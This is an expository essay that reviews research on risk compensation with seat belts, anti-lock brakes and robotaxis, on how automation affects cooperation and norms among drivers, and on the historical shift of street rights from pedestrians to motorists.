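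Later economists who used similar methods mostly found a smaller offset. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, re-estimated the original model with richer data and found little or no offset. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found an offset much smaller than the engineering gain. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down*, estimated a sizeable offset, but imprecisely. The disagreement is not surprising, because the rules took effect nationwide at about the same time, along with many other changes in cars, roads and drinking, which makes their effect hard to isolate.

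### Seat belt laws

American states passed seat belt laws in different years, which allows a better test. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* (2003), followed all 50 states and the District of Columbia from 1983 to 1997. They separated deaths inside cars from deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists. Seat belts can't protect the second group, so if belts make drivers careless, deaths in that group should rise.

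Cohen and Einav's study of seat belts found no clear evidence that people take more risks when cars are safer. It compared each state with itself over time, and used belt laws to isolate changes in belt use that were unrelated to how dangerous the roads were. A law raised belt use by about 11 percentage points, or 22 if the police could stop a driver just for not wearing a belt. Each extra point of belt use saved about 136 lives a year, with no statistically significant rise in deaths outside cars. When the study compared states without allowing for lasting differences between them, higher belt use went with more deaths both inside and outside cars, but this may be because people are more likely to buckle up where the roads are dangerous.

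There could still be a real effect even though the result isn't statistically significant. At the upper end of the 95 percent confidence interval, added deaths outside cars would cancel roughly a fifth of the lives saved inside cars in one of the two main models and two fifths in the other. The data are therefore consistent with no compensation or a moderate amount, but not with Peltzman's complete offset.

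In one version of Cohen and Einav's analysis, however, the stricter laws were associated with about 8 percent more deaths outside cars, which they could not explain. Anderson, Liang and Sabia (2022), in *Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities*, repeated the work with data up to 2019. In their main models, the stricter laws cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent and had no detectable effect on deaths outside them. But when they gave populous states more weight, moving from a weaker law to a stricter one was associated with more deaths outside cars in three of four versions. Some risk compensation may therefore be real, even though belts clearly save lives overall.

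### Anti-lock brakes

The strongest evidence for a large offset comes from anti-lock brakes, which stop the wheels from locking so the driver can still steer. Tests on closed tracks had shown clear advantages, and one forecast based on past crashes was that fitting the brakes to every car in Germany could cut severe crashes by 10 to 15 percent. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* describes how researchers tested the effect in traffic by randomly assigning Munich taxi drivers to cabs with or without the brakes. They collected crash data from 1981 to 1983 and studied driving behaviour and attitudes in 1985 and 1986.

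Drivers with anti-lock brakes had different types of crashes from drivers without them, but the two groups' overall crash rates did not differ. The researchers identified six ways drivers might have compensated for the safer brakes, including paying less attention because they felt safer. According to Wilde, observers who rode as ordinary passengers also saw drivers with anti-lock brakes turn more sharply and get into more conflicts with other traffic.

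Random assignment makes this a stronger design than Peltzman's, because careful drivers could not choose the safer cabs. But taxi drivers spend all day in their cars and earn more if they drive faster, so they may have had more opportunity and reason to compensate than most people. An equal number of crashes also does not prove that drivers took more risks, since some may have failed to use the brakes properly. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found more accidents among women and older men who drove cars with anti-lock brakes, even when they knew how the system worked. One explanation it considered was that younger men are better able to press the pedal hard enough.

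Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) studied individual drivers and found that riskier driving also appeared to offset the benefit of early airbags and anti-lock brakes. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* estimates that safer Formula One cars left the number of driver casualties unchanged between 1963 and 1973, which suggests that riskier driving offset the entire benefit.

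People usually offset only part of a safety improvement by taking more risks. With seat belts, which have no noticeable effect until a crash, the offset is small enough to be hard to detect. It has been nearly complete among people who gain a lot by going faster and can feel what the car will let them do, as a driver with better brakes can at every bend.

Crash tests do not measure compensation. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, note that in tests, wearing a seat belt reduces the risk of death by 45 percent, but a test cannot show whether belted drivers go out in worse weather. They expect driverless cars to be easier to study because the person inside no longer decides how fast to go or how closely to follow. But people outside the car can still respond to it. A pedestrian who trusts a car to stop immediately saves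 time by stepping out.

### The crossing game

In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) uses this game to analyse a crossing without traffic lights, where a pedestrian can step out or wait and a driver can yield or keep going.

| | Car yields | Car keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian steps out | Pedestrian saves time, driver loses time | Collision, much worse for the pedestrian |
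| Pedestrian waits | Both lose time | Driver saves time, pedestrian loses time |

The pedestrian and the car each want to go first, provided the other gives way. With a human driver, the pedestrian usually gives way, even where the law is on her side, because she has more to lose and the driver might be drunk or looking at a phone. A driverless car is never drunk or distracted, and it follows the law. If she knows this, she has no reason to believe the car will keep going, so her best choice is to step out and make it stop.

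A simplified version with invented numbers shows where the choice flips. Suppose a pedestrian thinks that being hit is 20,000 times as bad as having to wait, and count one wait as a cost of 1. Human drivers hit 1 in 10,000 of the people who step out and robots hit 1 in 50,000, as on the invented street in the case about changing settings. Then the expected cost of stepping out is

human driver: 20,000 × 1/10,000 = 2

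robot: 20,000 × 1/50,000 = 0.4.

She should wait for the human driver and step out in front of the robot. If she cannot tell them apart, her expected cost depends on the share s of cars that are robots:

2 × (1 − s) + 0.4 × s = 2 − 1.6s.

This falls below 1 when s passes 62.5 percent. Until that point she behaves as she did before the robots came, but beyond it she steps out in front of every car. In a real city, people differ in how much they fear a collision, so the change would be more gradual, but a trial with only a few robots could still miss it completely.

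### What the game assumes

Millard-Ball's prediction depends on several assumptions:

- Pedestrians can recognise a driverless car, or nearly all cars are driverless.
- The cars reliably yield, and pedestrians learn that they do.
- The car is slow enough, and can see far enough ahead, to stop in time.
- The city does not keep people off the road with fences or fines.

According to The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell*, driverless cars will arrive slowly among human-driven ones, and pedestrians will have trouble telling them apart at first, so they may wait until they are sure that a car has seen them. Waymo's robotaxis are easier to recognise than this suggests because they carry large sensors on the roof. People in San Francisco might therefore take more risks around them while they are still a small share of traffic. But someone who steps out in front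 of a robotaxi may still have to cross a second lane, where a human is driving.

The cars also have to keep yielding. *The war between autonomous cars and pedestrians*, in Maclean's, argues that they would because Volvo and Google had promised to accept liability for collisions and so had a strong reason to avoid hitting anyone. But Waymo has since been trying to make its cars drive more like people. If they sometimes edge forward instead of waiting, pedestrians have more reason to hesitate.

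If all the assumptions hold, the main result is slow traffic. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, a 2016 article about the work, Millard-Ball imagines city centres in 2050 where people cross at will, children play basketball in residential streets and cars are stuck. Some travellers would give up their cars and walk or cycle. A city could welcome this, or it could remove crossings and put up fences to keep the cars moving.

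### What pedestrians have done so far

Millard-Ball had not tested his theory when UC Santa Cruz's *Driving change* interviewed him. He said he wanted to step in front of a driverless car but always noticed the cars too late.

Other researchers have run experiments with cars that only looked driverless. For *Ghost Driver* (2016), Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues hid a driver inside a costume shaped like a car seat and drove past 67 people at a crosswalk and a roundabout. Pedestrians who said they had seen no driver still dealt with the car smoothly, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross. Rodríguez Palmeiro, van der Kint and colleagues found in a similar experiment, *Interaction between pedestrians and automated vehicles* (2018), that their 24 participants needed about the same gap to feel safe crossing whether or not the car seemed to be driving itself.

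Neither experiment supports the idea that people immediately take advantage of a driverless car. But Millard-Ball's pedestrians act on what they have learned about such cars, and the participants in both experiments had little or no experience of them. The people Sagheb and colleagues studied adapted to a robot after a few dozen encounters, and someone living in central San Francisco can meet that many robotaxis in a few days.

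The newest figures from robotaxi cities are crash counts. Waymo's low number of pedestrian injuries suggests that people are not stepping out recklessly in front of its cars, but these counts leave out anyone who stepped out and was not hurt.

None of this evidence tests the prediction well. The experiments measured behaviour but not learning, and although the crash counts cover years of experience, they don't record how people behaved. A good test would count how often people step out in front of robotaxis, and separately in front of other cars, on the same streets before and after robotaxis become common. It would then compare the change with that on similar streets with few robotaxis.

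### A chauffeur for a week

People may also travel more in driverless cars, mainly because they can work or sleep on the way and send the car on errands by itself, and less because the cars are safer. To measure this effect before anyone could buy such a car, researchers gave people a human chauffeur.

For *Projecting travelers into a world of self-driving vehicles* (2018), Harb, Xiao and colleagues recruited 13 people in the San Francisco Bay Area, including young adults, parents and retirees, and gave each household 60 hours of free chauffeur service to use within a week. They tracked the participants' travel that week and in the weeks before and after. During the chauffeured week, the participants' cars drove 83 percent farther. People made more trips, especially long trips and evening trips, and sent the car out without them.

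A pilot with 13 people can't give a reliable average. Harb, Malik and colleagues (2022) followed it with a larger experiment around Sacramento, *Glimpse of the Future*, in which 43 households had a chauffeur. Total vehicle miles rose by 60 percent and the number of trips by 25 percent. Trips with nobody from the household in the car accounted for more than half of the extra miles and 85 percent of the extra trips. Public transport use fell by 70 percent, ride-hailing by 55 percent, cycling by 38 percent and walking by 10 percent.

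So if a household's car used to drive 100 miles, it now drove 160, and the chauffeur was alone in the car for over 30 of the extra 60 miles. Some of that travel was clearly useful. Households where someone had difficulty getting around had some of the largest percentage increases.

Sixty percent is a rough guide to the long-run increase, which could be smaller or larger. The chauffeur was free, whereas a driverless car will cost money to buy. He was also a novelty, and people may have saved up errands for him or invented some. A chauffeur can carry shopping to the door or look after a child, which a car can't do. The people who signed up, all in northern California, may have been unusually curious about driverless cars. On the other hand, some people might move to a more distant suburb if they owned a car that drove itself, which nobody would do for a chauffeur who will soon be gone.

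Empty cars could be especially disruptive when many people want to be picked up at once. Millard-Ball imagines the end of a Super Bowl, when each spectator has told her car to creep around the block until she comes out. One car doing this would be annoying, but 70,000 would cause gridlock.

### Ride-hailing and robotaxis

Most people who use a driverless car today hail one instead of owning it, so the closest evidence on how these cars affect traffic comes from ride-hailing companies such as Uber and Lyft. *Do transportation network companies decrease or increase congestion?* (Erhardt, Roy and colleagues, 2019) compares San Francisco in 2010, when it had hardly any ride-hailing, with the city in 2016. The hours that vehicles lost to delay on weekdays rose by 62 percent. The researchers estimate that they would have risen by 22 percent without ride-hailing, because of population and job growth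 and other changes. The 22 percent figure comes from a traffic model, so the share of the increase attributed to ride-hailing depends on the model's accuracy.

Some of the extra traffic comes from drivers without passengers. For *The impact of ride-hailing on vehicle miles traveled* (2019), Henao and Marshall recorded 416 rides in the Denver area, with Henao as the driver. For every 100 miles with a passenger, he drove another 69 without one. They also asked passengers how they would otherwise have travelled, and estimated that ride-hailing led to about 83 percent more driving than there would have been without it. Henao could record the empty miles exactly, but one driver's habits may not be typical.

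Robotaxis may drive even more empty miles. By Hubbard's figure, nearly half of Waymo's driverless miles in California were empty, or almost one empty mile for every mile with a passenger. How much traffic this adds depends on how the passengers would otherwise have traveled. Someone who would have taken an Uber adds relatively little. If she would have driven herself, her trip now takes almost twice as many vehicle miles, and if she would have taken the bus, all of those miles are new. The mileage figures don't include what passengers would have done instead, so they can't show how much traffic a city would have without robotaxis.

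### Which responses could cancel a safety gain

Extra travel cancels a safety gain when the rise in miles makes up for the fall in crashes per mile. The break-even point is

extra travel needed = 1 ÷ (1 − reduction in crashes per mile) − 1.

The crash comparisons in the case for assessing against defined conditions give very different answers:

| Waymo's reduction in crashes per mile | Extra miles that would cancel it |
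|---|---|
| 35% (San Francisco, police-reportable crashes) | 54% |
| 68% (all cities, police-reportable crashes) | 213% |
| 82% (all cities, injury crashes) | 456% |

The Sacramento households' 60 percent increase in travel is far below the last two figures. If injury crashes per mile fell by 82 percent and miles traveled rose by 60 percent, a city would still have 71 percent fewer injury crashes. If the San Francisco figure were typical, the same increase in travel would leave the city with 4 percent more crashes than before. Extra travel is therefore unlikely to cancel the reduction in injuries, but it could cancel a small reduction in minor crashes, and it would add to congestion.

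Pedestrians would also have to take extreme risks in front of robots to cancel out the safety gain. Waymo's figures imply about 92 percent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. If its cars drove 60 percent further and pedestrians stepped out in front of them twice as often, there would still be about 76 percent fewer of these crashes than with human drivers, provided that stepping out was no more dangerous each time than it is now.

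A small safety benefit is much easier to cancel out than a large one. A brake that should prevent 10 to 15 percent of severe crashes loses all of its benefit if drivers become slightly less careful, as they may have done in Munich. A driver-assistance system that leaves a human in charge could lose its benefit in the same way, because the driver can respond to the extra safety by driving faster or paying less attention.

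The most serious possibility is that pedestrians also become bolder in front of human drivers, because on the invented street the safety gain from a few robots was cancelled when people stepped into the road slightly more often. No study of robotaxis so far could have detected such a small change in habits.

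## Do robots change how people treat one another?

On a lane too narrow for two cars to pass, drivers often take turns pulling over. A driver who gives way gains nothing at the time, but she expects other drivers to do the same for her. This norm governs how people treat one another, unlike the habit of stepping out in front of robot cars because they always brake, which is a change in how pedestrians treat cars. If automation weakened the norm, an assessor who had measured crashes among considerate drivers would be assuming more consideration than drivers still showed. Most of the evidence on whether automation weakens such norms comes from short games played for small sums of money.

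### Two cars on one road

*Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans* (Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis, 2023) reports the best-known of these experiments. It had 300 participants, recruited online in the United States and put in 150 pairs. Each pair drove two robot cars, about six centimetres long, towards each other on a single road, steering over the internet using a camera on the car. A player could stay on the road or pull off it, which cut the car's speed by 75 percent. The bonus for each round started at $1.50 and shrank until the car reached the far end, and a player who crashed or took more than 30 seconds earned nothing. Each pair played ten rounds.

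This is the game of chicken again, now between two drivers. Let b be what a player earns by driving straight through and c the cost of swerving off the road. Your earnings are then:

| | Other player goes straight | Other player swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight | 0 (crash) | b |
| You swerve | b − c | b − c |

If b is 10 and c is 4, a player who expects the other to go straight does better to swerve, earning 6 instead of 0, and one who expects the other to swerve does better to go straight, earning 10 instead of 6. Two players who always swerve earn 6 each per round, while two who take turns swerving average 8. But one of them has to swerve first without knowing whether the other will return the favour.

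Some pairs had automatic steering, which swerved the car off the road at the last moment if the driver had not done so. If both players go straight, they no longer crash. Each earns b − c*, where c* is the cost of an automatic swerve. If c* is 3, the table becomes:

| | Other player goes straight | Other player swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight | 7 | 10 |
| You swerve | 6 | 6 |

Going straight now earns a player more whatever the other player does. Shirado and colleagues describe this as a change from chicken to a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by being selfish although both would do better by cooperating. The description fits if cooperating means taking turns, which still earns each player an average of 8, compared with 7 when both go straight. But if both swerve in a single round, each gets only 6, so the description does not fit that case. In general,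 taking turns earns more than relying on the automatic steering only if c* is more than half of c.

The players responded as the tables predict. Without messages, one player gave way to the other in 34.6 percent of rounds when they drove manually, but in only 4.7 percent with automatic steering. Half of the pairs could also send each other two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which helped manual drivers to take turns:

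| Type of car | Turn-taking without messages | Turn-taking with messages |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both aids | 5.3% | 5.3% |

In a two-player driving game, automatic braking stopped a car once when it came close to the other player's car, and the driver then had to decide what to do. With this braking, the share of rounds in which one player gave way rose to 48.6 percent, apparently because slower cars gave people time to read each other's intentions. Automation therefore doesn't always make people less considerate. Drivers with automatic steering, however, sped up and often passed each other before they could exchange a message.

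### What the players lost

Automatic steering also reduced crashes significantly. Manual drivers without messages crashed in 10.7 percent of rounds. Among pairs who could send messages, the steering aid raised average earnings from $0.558 to $0.654 a round, or about 17 percent. Players with the aid also earned more than the manual drivers who had managed to take turns. They therefore did not lose money when they stopped taking turns, as they would have in a prisoner's dilemma, because the aid had made taking turns unnecessary.

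Shirado and colleagues also scored how far each player's driving helped or hindered the other player. By this score, players acted purely in their own interest 13.6 percent of the time when they drove manually and 79.3 percent of the time with automatic steering. The increase overstates the change in people's attitudes, because drivers got no credit when the car swerved for them, so someone who trusted it to do so counted as purely self-interested.

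The results for cars with both aids are better evidence that something besides money had changed. These cars braked once, then slowed to a quarter of their speed and swerved, which made an automatic swerve cost more than a manual one. Taking turns was again the most profitable arrangement, and players who could not send messages gave way about as often as those with automatic braking alone. Yet even the pairs who could send messages took turns in only 5.3 percent of rounds, compared with 24.7 percent for manual drivers. One explanation the researchers offer is that players who could not crash head-on no longer felt they had a problem to solve together.

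To test whether the effect lasted, they switched the steering aid off after the fifth round in 15 further pairs and told both players. In the last five rounds, the players did not give way significantly more often than expected had the aid stayed on, and their driving did not change significantly either. By contrast, 15 pairs who started with manual driving gave way less often as soon as the aid came on.

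If drivers on real roads behaved like this, they would keep swerving late after losing the aid that made it safe. But with only 15 pairs, a moderate recovery could have gone unnoticed. Each pair's behavior also depended mostly on what it had done in the previous round, so two players who had always swerved together may have kept doing so out of habit. They had known each other for only a few minutes, and the habit might have faded by the twentieth round or as soon as they met new partners.

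*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with 240 people, compared the robot cars with virtual cars on a screen. Pairs of manual drivers who could send messages took turns in 24.7 percent of rounds with robot cars and 17.3 percent with virtual ones. With automatic steering, nobody took turns in either setting. One of these players commented, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver", while several manual drivers wrote about what "we" had done. The follow-up shows that the result doesn't depend on driving a physical car, but it isn't an independent replication, because largely the same team ran it using the same game.

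### Deciding before the journey

*Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) found that automation can make people more cooperative. People cooperated more when they programmed a driverless car in advance than when they made the decisions while driving.

Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes the first experiment, in which 96 Americans played a prisoner's dilemma with three other people. Each decided whether to turn on the air conditioning after their simulated car stopped, which meant choosing between their own comfort and the environment, according to Cosmos' *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*. Half chose in the moment, and the other half programmed the car to choose. Those who programmed the car cooperated more, regardless of how much they valued other people's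 interests to begin with. De Melo and colleagues explain that a selfish short-term reward is less noticeable to someone writing instructions than to someone sitting in a hot car.

USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) reports that the experiments involved 1,225 volunteers in total. In the U.S. Army's *Pre-programming autonomous machines promotes selfless decision-making*, Gratch says the result surprised the researchers, who had expected machine representatives to make people more selfish, as earlier work on human intermediaries had suggested.

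Other experiments have found similar effects. *Social Decisions and Fairness Change When People's Interests Are Represented* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2018) reports four earlier studies in which people divided money and negotiated more fairly through a programmed agent than face to face. *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also reports more cooperation when people program a vehicle ahead of time. In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, groups that had to pool contributions to avert a shared loss succeeded more often when members let artificial agents play for them. The benefit was smaller in groups that mixed people and agents, and traffic will be mixed in this way for a long time.

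People may program their machines less generously once they experience the drawbacks. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* also reports that personal experience influences how people program their machines. An owner who arrives late every day because their car keeps letting others in might choose a less generous setting. Air conditioning is also a mild test of generosity, because a driver who goes without it doesn't have to watch others cut in. In a robotaxi, the company programs the car instead of the passenger, and it has to consider its journey times and liability as well as other people's convenience.

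### Machines as partners

In the Shirado experiments, both players always had the same aid. Suppose instead that only one car has automatic steering and that a single automatic swerve is enough to prevent a crash. If the other driver knows this, she never has to give way, because she earns 10 by going straight whatever her opponent does and only 6 by swerving. A human driver who meets a robot car designed to avoid every collision is in much the same position.

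Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithm exploitation*, tested whether people take advantage of such partners. Across nine experiments, people played money games against either an anonymous human or an artificial intelligence (AI) program. In the trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or leave the decision to the second player. The second player can then take 70 points each, or 100 for herself and nothing for her partner. The results for the first four games were:

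| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% |

The players trusted the AI to cooperate. In the trust game, 83 percent of second players expected the AI to cooperate, and 79 percent expected a human to. In the stag hunt, a player who betrays a cooperative partner earns more than the partner but less than he would have earned by cooperating. In that game, the difference between how players treated human and AI partners was not statistically significant. Karpus and colleagues conclude that people exploit a cooperative machine for their own gain, not just to beat it. They also found that people felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI.

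How people treat a machine depends partly on whether they think their behaviour affects a person. In an experiment by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans* project, people who knew that a human would receive a machine's earnings were almost twice as willing to share money with it as people who were told nothing about this. Drivers might therefore be more considerate towards a robotaxi carrying a passenger than towards an empty one.

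A machine's behaviour also affects how much people cooperate with it. *Cooperation with autonomous machines through culture and emotion* found that participants in Japan and the United States generally cooperated less with machines than with humans, except when the machine's virtual face signalled an intention to cooperate. *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly* found that people cooperated with agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, as much as with humans when the agents behaved fairly, but not when they behaved altruistically. If this holds on the road, a robot car that always yields will get less cooperation than one that sometimes takes its turn.

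### Why the results differ

The experiments seem to disagree about whether automation makes people selfish, but they gave the machine different jobs:

| Experiment | What the machine does | When people decide | Who bears the cost of selfishness | Effect on cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shirado and colleagues, automatic steering | Prevents the crash | During the encounter | A person in another car | Lower |
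| De Melo and colleagues | Carries out instructions | Beforehand | Other people | Higher |
| Karpus and colleagues | Plays as the partner | During the game | A machine | Lower |

Automatic steering removed the risk of a crash, which had given drivers a reason to give way. People who programmed a car in advance still faced the consequences of selfishness, but they made the decision at a calmer moment. Both effects can therefore occur in the same car. An owner might choose a considerate setting at home and still stop watching for other drivers once she trusts the car to avoid them.

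The Karpus experiments measured how people treat machines, not how they then treat one another. A norm between people would weaken only if the behaviour spread, so that a driver who has learned to cut in front of robots also cuts in front of humans. The finding about guilt suggests that people distinguish between the two. But a driver can do this only if she can see which cars are robots, and she may cut in out of habit before she checks.

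### Rules that benefit nobody directly

Many norms, such as dress codes, give nobody a direct material benefit, unlike taking turns on a narrow road, which helps the driver who gets through. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call these silly rules, although the people who follow them may care about them deeply. The paper's example is arrow-making among the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, and keep them warm in smoke. On nine foraging trips, they carried 402 arrows and used 9. The others mock the one man who makes his arrows too long and decorates them with bright feathers.

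Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help people find out whether their group still enforces its rules. In their model, two group members at a time, a possible victim and a bystander, meet an outsider who will break a rule if he can get away with it. Some members are punishers, who always punish a violation they witness, and the outsider obeys only if the bystander is a punisher. The victim gains 1 when the outsider obeys an important rule and loses 1 when he breaks it, but a silly rule doesn't affect the victim either way. Punishers lose a small amount at every encounter by signalling that they are punishers.

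If p is the share of punishers, a victim's average payoff under an important rule is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1. Ignoring the cost of signalling, belonging to the group is therefore worthwhile only if more than half of its members are punishers. Members don't know the share, so they estimate it from the people they meet and leave if the prospects look too poor.

Rule density is the share of encounters governed by silly rules, which exist in addition to the important ones. Suppose that 70 percent of members are punishers, but one member believes, because of a rumour, that only 40 percent are. She gives this belief the same weight as having met 4 punishers and 6 non-punishers. If her next ten encounters include 7 punishers, her estimate rises to 11 out of 20, or 55 percent, and she has a reason to stay. To learn this without silly rules, she has to risk a loss in all ten encounters, whereas at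 a density of 90 percent she typically has to risk a loss in only one.

In simulations of groups with 100 members, the benefit of silly rules depended on punishers losing little by them. When punishers lost 0.02 per encounter, groups with a high density of silly rules collapsed quickly. If 95 percent of encounters involve silly rules, there are 20 encounters for each important one, so a punisher loses 0.4 for every important encounter, where only 1 is at stake. When the loss per encounter was much smaller, groups with many silly rules kept more of their members after a false alarm about enforcement. They also broke up faster when there really were too few punishers, which the researchers count as an advantage because staying was no longer worthwhile.

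These simulations include no machines, so they don't show what would happen if large numbers of self-driving cars joined human traffic. The cars might obey every speed limit but never thank another driver or show annoyance at one who jumps a queue. People would then have fewer chances to see whether others keep and enforce the rules, and a false rumour that nobody does might spread more easily. Engineers could program some of these courtesies into the cars, but drivers may learn little from a machine's thanks about what other people expect of them.

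### What a robot's answers suggest

Robots that talk could affect norms more directly. Jackson and Williams describe a problem in how robots handle unclear commands. A robot has to interpret a command before it can judge whether to obey, so its software may ask for clarification before any moral reasoning. If a child tells a household robot to smash her brother's model plane, and he has two, the robot may ask which one she means. It might refuse as soon as she answers, but its question suggests that it would be willing to smash either.

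In experiments, when a robot asked people to clarify a command to do something forbidden, the question misled them about what the robot was willing to do and weakened their sense that the act was forbidden in that situation. Designers could avoid this by having the robot check whether it would carry out any version of the command before it asks. However, the experiments measured people's judgements about the immediate situation, not how they treated other people weeks later.

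The evidence on voice assistants and politeness is weaker still. The reports of rude or odd speech that Coggins and Steinert rely on don't show how common the problem is, though they may be accurate for the users they describe. Someone who barks orders at a speaker may have barked orders at their family before they owned one. To find out whether an assistant changes how people talk to each other, researchers would have to record the same people before and after they get one.

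### From ten rounds to a norm

The players on the single road could take turns without any beliefs about what drivers in general do or expect, because each could repay the other in the next round. A driver in a city rarely meets the same stranger twice. She gives way because people there generally do, or because someone might honk if she didn't. In Pittsburgh, for example, drivers often let the first car turning left go ahead of the oncoming traffic when the light turns green.

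It is hard to tell whether a norm among strangers would be more or less robust than turn-taking between two players. It could be more robust because a city's drivers can put up with many selfish people before they stop expecting courtesy, while one selfish partner is enough to end turn-taking in a pair. But a selfish stranger also escapes punishment more easily, which could make the norm weaker. Shirado and colleagues think their game best fits sparsely populated places such as quiet neighbourhoods, and they call for tests with more people.

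The stakes in the game were also low, and the whole task took about 18 minutes. The 2025 follow-up acknowledges that people in real cars might be more cautious. It also cites research finding that people's choices in such games correlate with how they coordinate in real life. That correlation supports using games to study who cooperates, but it doesn't show that a change produced in a laboratory will last outside it.

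The strongest evidence from the games is about how people first respond to a new incentive. Turn-taking disappeared with automatic steering whether the cars were real or virtual and whether or not people could send messages, and there is a simple reason to expect this. A lasting change of norm would require people to stay less considerate after the incentive has gone, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

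Researchers could look for such a change on real roads by watching encounters between two drivers who both steer for themselves. If these drivers gave way less often as automatic steering spread among the cars around them, while drivers in similar towns with few such cars showed no such decline, the incentives in their own cars could not explain the difference. Their expectations of one another would probably have changed.

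## How far past technologies changed the societies that adopted them

American drivers and pedestrians have already been through one large change in norms about who may use a street and who has to look out for whom. It took about twenty years, and historians can trace it through court rulings, newspapers and trade journals. A ten-round game can't show change over such a long period. Researchers have also studied what happened when other technologies reached societies that had not had them. Daily life sometimes changed a great deal and sometimes much less than an expert had predicted. The hardest question is often whether the technology caused the change.

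### Who had a right to the street

*Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) describes how Americans used city streets before cars were common. Streetcars and horse-drawn wagons shared them with vendors pushing carts, adults crossing wherever they liked and children playing. By custom, the street was open to anyone who did not endanger or obstruct others. In 1910 most people, including many motorists, would have agreed that the street was no place for fast driving, and that a motorist who went faster than the older traffic was solely responsible for any harm. But people bought cars for their speed, so by that standard a driver who used a car as its maker intended was misusing the street.

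Courts mostly sided with pedestrians. A Chicago judge ruled in 1913 that the streets belonged to the city and not to motorists. Another Illinois judge later struck down a city's requirement that pedestrians cross at right angles or on crosswalks. History News Network quotes Norton as saying that under the old rule "it was drivers' job to avoid you, not your job to avoid them".

Lawmakers tried to limit cars to the speed of existing traffic. In 1906 the median state speed limit in cities was ten miles an hour, but the police could hardly enforce these limits. Traffic accidents probably killed well over 210,000 Americans between 1920 and 1929, three or four times as many as in the decade before. About three quarters of those killed in cities were pedestrians. *The Modern Moloch*, an episode of the podcast 99% Invisible, describes a 1923 newspaper cartoon in which a driver kneels before the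 grille of a car and offers it a bowl of dead children.

In the same year 42,000 people in Cincinnati, more than a tenth of the population, signed petitions for a local law that would have required every car to have a governor, a device to shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. Most of the police chiefs a magazine asked in 1926 also favoured governors, by 318 to 161. But Cincinnati's car trade paid for a large campaign against the law, and voters rejected it overwhelmingly.

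Norton argues that this scare, more than any other event, taught the car industry and its allies, who called themselves "motordom", that winning single votes would not be enough. As long as people saw cars as intruders, somebody would propose such a law again. Motordom needed people to use the street differently and to hold pedestrians responsible for their own safety, rather than require governors that would make cars fit the way people already used the street.

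### How blame moved to the pedestrian

Motorists already had a suitable insult in "jaywalker." A "jay" was a country simpleton lost in the city, and a jaywalker was at first someone who got in the way of other people on the pavement. By 1913 the word more often meant a pedestrian who wandered across the road without regard for cars. It was still rude enough in 1915 that the *New York Times* protested when the city's police commissioner applied it to anyone who crossed in the middle of a block.

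Cities began to paint crosswalks around 1915, but most pedestrians ignored them. In Kansas City, women used their parasols to hit policemen who tried to keep them out of the road. Because rules alone had achieved little, motor clubs and local safety councils turned to ridicule. In 1921, Boy Scouts in Grand Rapids, Michigan, handed out cards telling pedestrians that they were jaywalking, and that cutting corners had been acceptable when traffic was horse-drawn but "conditions have changed". Campaigners in San Francisco pulled people off the street into mock trials. At a safety parade in New York, a clown played a jaywalker while a slow Model T repeatedly bumped him from behind.

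Some people fought back. One Michigan couple crossed only outside the crosswalks and collected about 15 warning cards. Critics also tried to shame reckless motorists by calling them "jay drivers", but no organisation with motordom's reach took up the phrase, and it never caught on.

Before 1924, newspapers usually blamed the motorist for an accident. That year the National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major carmaker except Ford, set up an accident news service. Reporters filled in its forms, and the Chamber used them to judge who was at fault and sent statistics back to the papers. George Graham, the manufacturer behind the plan, had said before the first forms came in that pedestrians were at fault in most accidents. By November, Bruce Cobb, a New York traffic magistrate, had noticed a new fashion for blaming jaywalkers for 70 to 90 percent of all accidents. He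 suspected that the industry was putting up a smokescreen.

A Los Angeles ordinance that took effect in January 1925 required pedestrians to cross downtown streets only at crosswalks and to obey signals. A traffic commission dominated by car interests had hired Miller McClintock, a Harvard doctoral student, to draft it. McClintock told the press that the old common-law rule, which gave walkers and drivers equal rights in all parts of the roadway, had to give way to modern transport. The local automobile club persuaded the city to delay enforcement while radio stations broadcast talks on the new rules every night for a week.

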